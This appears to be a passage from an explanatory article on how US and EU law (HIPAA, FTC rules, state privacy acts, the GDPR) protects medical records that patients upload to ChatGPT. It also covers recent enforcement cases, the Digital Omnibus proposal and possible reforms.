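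HIPAA stops applying to a health record once it has been de-identified. One approved way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and most dates more specific than a year, as long as the hospital doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The US health department wrote that list in 2000, long before an AI agent could search the web for the person who matches a record, at a few dollars per person.

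### Why HIPAA does not follow the record

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 mainly to help people keep their health insurance when they changed jobs and to standardise electronic billing. It authorised privacy rules only for the organisations in that system: insurers, billing clearinghouses, and healthcare providers that bill electronically. A 2009 law made their contractors directly liable too. Whether HIPAA applies therefore depends on who holds a record and on whose behalf, regardless of how sensitive the record is.

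When the patient uploads her record, OpenAI is working for her, not the hospital, so HIPAA doesn't cover the copy on OpenAI's servers. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy. If a doctor pasted the same record into a personal ChatGPT account, the hospital would probably have broken HIPAA, because it has no contract with OpenAI for that account.

### What protects the uploaded copy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a general rule that companies may not deceive people or treat them unfairly. OpenAI doesn't have to promise that it won't train on a medical record, but if it makes that promise and breaks it, the FTC can sue. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this rule, but it can obtain an order that restricts what the company does next.

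It is harder to judge when a company may change a privacy promise. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of unfairly applying a new privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one, and Gateway settled. The FTC could make the same argument against OpenAI if the company trained on health conversations from before November 2026, when its notice began to allow such training. A user who starts a conversation under the new terms would have a much weaker complaint.

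The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT's health feature seems to qualify, since it can combine hospital records with data from Apple Health. An ordinary chat with one uploaded file is less likely to qualify. Covered companies must notify their users of a breach, and the FTC can seek fines if they don't.

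Under this rule, a breach can include a company sharing users' health information without their permission. In 2023 the FTC accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, of sharing such information with Facebook and Google and failing to notify those users. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act gives the patient more control. A company needs her consent to collect or use her health data beyond what is necessary for a service she requested, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. She can demand to see her data and have it deleted, and she can sue if the company breaks the law. OpenAI acknowledges that information in its health feature may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

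A Washington patient could use this law to challenge training on her health conversations. She would argue that OpenAI can explain her blood sugar results without training on them, and that leaving a default setting unchanged isn't consent. OpenAI might reply that it removes enough identifying details that the law no longer covers the text. The evidence on re-identification suggests that this argument would be stronger for a short question than for a long medical history.

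Nevada's law imposes similar duties but doesn't let patients sue, so they depend on the state attorney general to enforce it. The law also defines health data more narrowly, as information that a company uses to identify someone's health status.

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see, correct and delete personal data that large companies hold about them, including data unrelated to health, and limit some uses of sensitive data. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the act, and residents can sue only over certain data breaches. A separate California law on medical confidentiality covers some software that stores medical information for patients, so it might also cover ChatGPT's health feature.

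Laws written specifically for chatbots add little protection for the uploaded record. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with self-harm, children and telling users that they are talking to a machine. Since May 2025, Utah has barred suppliers of mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing users' messages, with some exceptions, but that law probably doesn't cover general assistants.

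States can also use their ordinary consumer-protection laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Many of their claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

### The argument over ChatGPT Health

Privacy groups objected as soon as OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warns in The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* that patients who share their records lose HIPAA's protection. She argues that OpenAI is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time.

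This claim is right about HIPAA but somewhat overstated about everything else. State laws bind OpenAI regardless of what it promises, and the FTC may object if the company applies new terms to data collected under the old ones. But a patient in a state without a strong privacy law depends largely on OpenAI's promises. By November, OpenAI had changed its terms much as Geoghegan had warned it could.

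Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted an airtight separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories, especially as OpenAI moved into advertising. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement to use a separate space. Crawford also asked how the company would respond when the police requested health data, and whether it would tell the user. OpenAI's November notice allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that the law requires it, but doesn't commit it to telling the user.

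The notice also allows OpenAI to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction, such as a merger. The Record cites the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, whose customers discovered that their genetic data was for sale. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, but that promise covers its ordinary business and may not apply if someone buys the company.

OpenAI argues that the feature is useful and has extra safeguards. At launch it added purpose-built encryption to its promises about training and a separate space, and said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Many of them would have typed in their results anyway, so stronger protection than an ordinary chat offers was an improvement for them, but the November terms reduced that advantage.

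### The same upload in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the German patient's record whether a hospital or a technology company holds it. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary owes her duties under the GDPR for her ChatGPT account.

The company first needs a lawful basis, one of six reasons the GDPR accepts for using personal data. To answer the patient's question, it can rely on its contract with her. For training, AI companies often rely instead on legitimate interest. The company must have a lawful interest, the use must be necessary for it, and the patient's own interests must not outweigh it. Under this basis, the company doesn't have to ask her first, but she can object.

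Health data needs a second justification because the GDPR bans its use unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the most likely exception here, and legitimate interest isn't one. Uploading a record shows that the patient wants an answer about it, but may not count as explicit consent. An upload is much harder to read as explicit consent to training a model.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only a small part of it is sensitive. A provider that trains on European chats therefore depends on filters to find the health data, and those filters miss some of it.

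Under purpose limitation, a company that wants to use the record for something other than answering the question generally also has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include how sensitive the data is, what the patient would expect and how the new use might affect her.

She can also demand a copy of her data, including saved notes about her, and ask the company to erase it. The company normally has a month to respond. It can sometimes refuse to erase the data, for example when it needs it for a legal claim. People who never opened an account have these rights too. If a manager in Germany pasted an employee's clinic letter into an assistant, the employee could ask the provider to erase it, though she would first have to find out that the provider had it.

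| | Hospital's assistant, US | ChatGPT upload, US | ChatGPT upload, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | HIPAA | FTC rules and state laws | GDPR |
| Who owes the duties | The hospital and its contractor | OpenAI | OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |
| Can she get a copy? | Yes | In many states | Yes |
| Can she demand deletion? | No | In many states | Yes, with exceptions |
| Can she sue? | Not under HIPAA | In Washington, and in California over some breaches | Yes |
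| Who enforces it? | Office for Civil Rights and state attorneys general | FTC, state attorneys general and California's privacy agency | Mainly the Irish regulator, and the courts |

### Whether a model contains personal data

If a provider has already trained on the German patient's record, her right to erasure may depend on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data, because their weights hold only fragments and statistical relationships.

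The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each model separately. To call a model anonymous, the developer must show that someone is very unlikely to be able to extract training data about a person from it, and that ordinary queries are very unlikely to produce such data. Regulators should consider every method that the developer or an outsider is reasonably likely to use.

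The developer's evidence can include how it filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction and membership inference attacks. This test is sensible, but research on memorisation shows that it is hard to meet, because one attack's failure doesn't prove that a better one would also fail.

The Opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the training data or, in serious cases, the model itself. If the developer later makes the model properly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even though the training broke the law. This gives developers a reason to test for memorisation and reduce it. The Opinion doesn't examine the special rules for health data, so it doesn't answer the German patient's most important question.

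### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, made the best-known attempt to apply these rules to ChatGPT. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) arose from a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the breach to it, training models without first identifying a lawful basis, giving people too little information, and not checking users' ages. The fine also covered OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante then ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

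The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, when a company operates across Europe, the regulator in the country of its main European office normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main European office. The judge ruled that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, *Sentenza*, 2026).

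The Garante had sent Ireland the file on continuing violations and kept the ones it considered finished. The judge rejected this distinction, partly because European regulators had described the guidance in their 2019 opinion as "mainly" concerning continuing violations, which implied that it covered others too. The court also wanted a clear cut-off that didn't require it to examine the violations before deciding who could punish them, so it chose the date of the regulator's final decision.

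This gives companies and regulators certainty, but it may let some violations go unpunished. *Establish, Then Escape*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU and is therefore being investigated by about a dozen European regulators. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an office in one EU country just before a regulator fined it, and all those cases would have to move there.

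The gap is most worrying for a single past event, such as an unreported breach. If a company is still training on chats, the Irish regulator can examine that continuing conduct. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that Ireland will take up the unresolved allegations, including the one about training. National regulators can still take urgent temporary measures. The Garante could appeal when the ruling came out, but there has been no public sign that it did.

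The Garante can still fine companies that have no lead regulator. In July 2026 it fined the US operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the failings included informing users poorly and doing too little to protect children. The operator had also been late to name an EU representative, which only companies without an office in the EU have to do.

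Strong rights help the German patient only if someone enforces them. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* cites official figures that 1.3% of European data-protection cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. It also quotes the privacy group noyb's claim that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large technology companies. Many minor complaints don't deserve a fine, and appeals explain much of the gap between fines imposed and fines collected. Still, a company deciding whether to train on chats has little reason to expect a quick penalty.

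### Europe's proposed change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the proposal would recognise AI development and operation as a legitimate interest and exempt some sensitive data left in AI systems from the GDPR's ban on processing such data. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for a company that can reasonably identify the person. A company holding de-identified chats could then argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to them, even if someone else could identify the writers.

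National governments have disagreed with parts of this plan and changed their own position. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that a compromise text in May 2026 removed both the legitimate-interest rule for AI and the new definition of personal data. The Council of the EU restored the AI rule in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

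Under the governments' version, companies could develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. noyb's *AI* calls this "digital expropriation". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that providers already rely on legitimate interest, so the change would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. Both are partly right, because the practice would change little but people would lose one of their best arguments against it.

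None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. The exemption for sensitive data matters more for the German patient than the rule on legitimate interest, because it could remove the second justification that a company now needs to train on her record.

### Consent as a legal defence

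A current US lawsuit tests how much a user agrees to by accepting a provider's terms. In Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 May, Amargo Couture alleges that OpenAI disclosed her ChatGPT queries about health and money to Meta and Google through tracking code on the ChatGPT website, including the Facebook Pixel. When a page loads, the Pixel makes the browser send a second message to Meta with the page's address and other details. If the user is logged in to Facebook, the message also includes a cookie with their Facebook ID, which can be used to find their profile.

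Couture relies on laws against wiretapping. Federal law usually requires the consent of only one party to a communication, and OpenAI is a party to its own chats, so she needs an exception to that rule. California requires everyone's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $5 billion if a million users each proved one violation.

OpenAI asked the court on 19 August to dismiss the amended case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its main argument, that all the plaintiff's claims fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), OpenAI also says that she uses Facebook and Google, whose terms disclose their own data practices, and that she wrongly describes common website tools as eavesdropping.

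Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports that the amended complaint quotes OpenAI's own marketing, a company report calling ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day. OpenAI answers that its policies make no exception for health questions. Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

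Other recent rulings in California suggest that the subject of the data may matter. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that an online pharmacy had let Meta intercept users' health information, finding that consent did not justify ending that part of the case early (Mealey's, *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims*, 2026). In September another judge dismissed a suit over voice recordings because the user had agreed to Meta's terms when he opened his account (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). A third judge let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings. Dinzeo suggests in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) that this ruling may offer clues for cases about ChatGPT.

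The best argument for OpenAI's defence is that whether a contract is binding can't depend on whether each customer read it. Courts usually ask whether the terms would have told a reasonable reader what the company does. If users could escape any clause by showing they hadn't read it, companies couldn't rely on even clear and fair terms.

But research shows that people often accept privacy policies without knowing what is in them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child in exchange for joining. Malki and colleagues found similar gaps in what British users knew about AI assistants.

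Some consent defences could still succeed despite this evidence. A user can reasonably expect OpenAI to employ a company that stores its data, even if she never read the relevant clause. She is much less likely to expect a question about her diabetes to reach an advertising company along with her Facebook ID. If Couture proves her allegation, a general statement that prompts may go to third parties should not be enough to establish consent. A short notice at the moment of sharing would be much better evidence of agreement.

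The same click would be less likely to count as valid consent under the other laws that apply to uploaded records. Washington law does not treat accepting broad terms as consent. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, according to PPC Land.

### Three possible reforms

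King and colleagues recommend that companies train on chats only if users opt in. In the British survey, 7% of users had opted out, which left the chats of the other 93% available for training. If just as few users opted in, that share would fall to 7%.

That is also the main argument against the change, since providers would lose most of their real conversations. The few people who opted in might also differ from other users, so models could improve less for older users or speakers of smaller languages. Providers could respond by paying people for their chats or explaining more clearly why they want the data. For ordinary chats, the choice depends on how much model quality matters compared with control over personal data. For health conversations, opting in is the better rule, because the possible harm is greater.

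A second proposal is to delete chats by default after a short period, such as 30 days, unless the user saves them. This would reduce what a thief, a contractor or a court could obtain, and protect people who never open the settings. A patient who shares a medical record with an assistant rarely needs the AI company to store a copy for years, because the hospital keeps the original.

Short retention would protect many people, and its drawbacks would be modest. Some users would lose conversations they wanted, and someone harmed by a chatbot's advice might lose the evidence. Providers would also find it harder to detect abuse spread over several months. A reminder before deletion would prevent most of the unwanted losses, and keeping flagged chats longer would help providers detect some of the abuse. A court could still suspend the deletions, as one did in the copyright case against OpenAI.

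The third reform would apply health-privacy duties to whoever holds the data. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill in November 2025 that would extend protections like HIPAA's to health apps and devices. A patient's blood sugar results are just as sensitive on OpenAI's servers as in the hospital, but few patients know that different legal protections apply once they upload them.

It is hard to decide what counts as health data in a chat, and even the two studies of donated ChatGPT histories defined it very differently. A broad rule could force providers to scan every message for signs of illness and label the people who wrote them, which would create more sensitive data. Copying HIPAA's rules wouldn't give patients everything they want, since HIPAA includes no right to deletion and allows many uses without consent.

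A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could cover records that a patient imports from a hospital, clinic or health device, and any conversation, note or summary that draws on them. The provider already knows when it opens such a record, so it wouldn't have to guess which chats are about health. The provider could use the information to answer the patient but would need separate permission to train on it, use it for advertising or pass it to a buyer of the company. The rule wouldn't cover a diagnosis that someone types from memory, but a record would keep its protection when the assistant repeats it in a reply.
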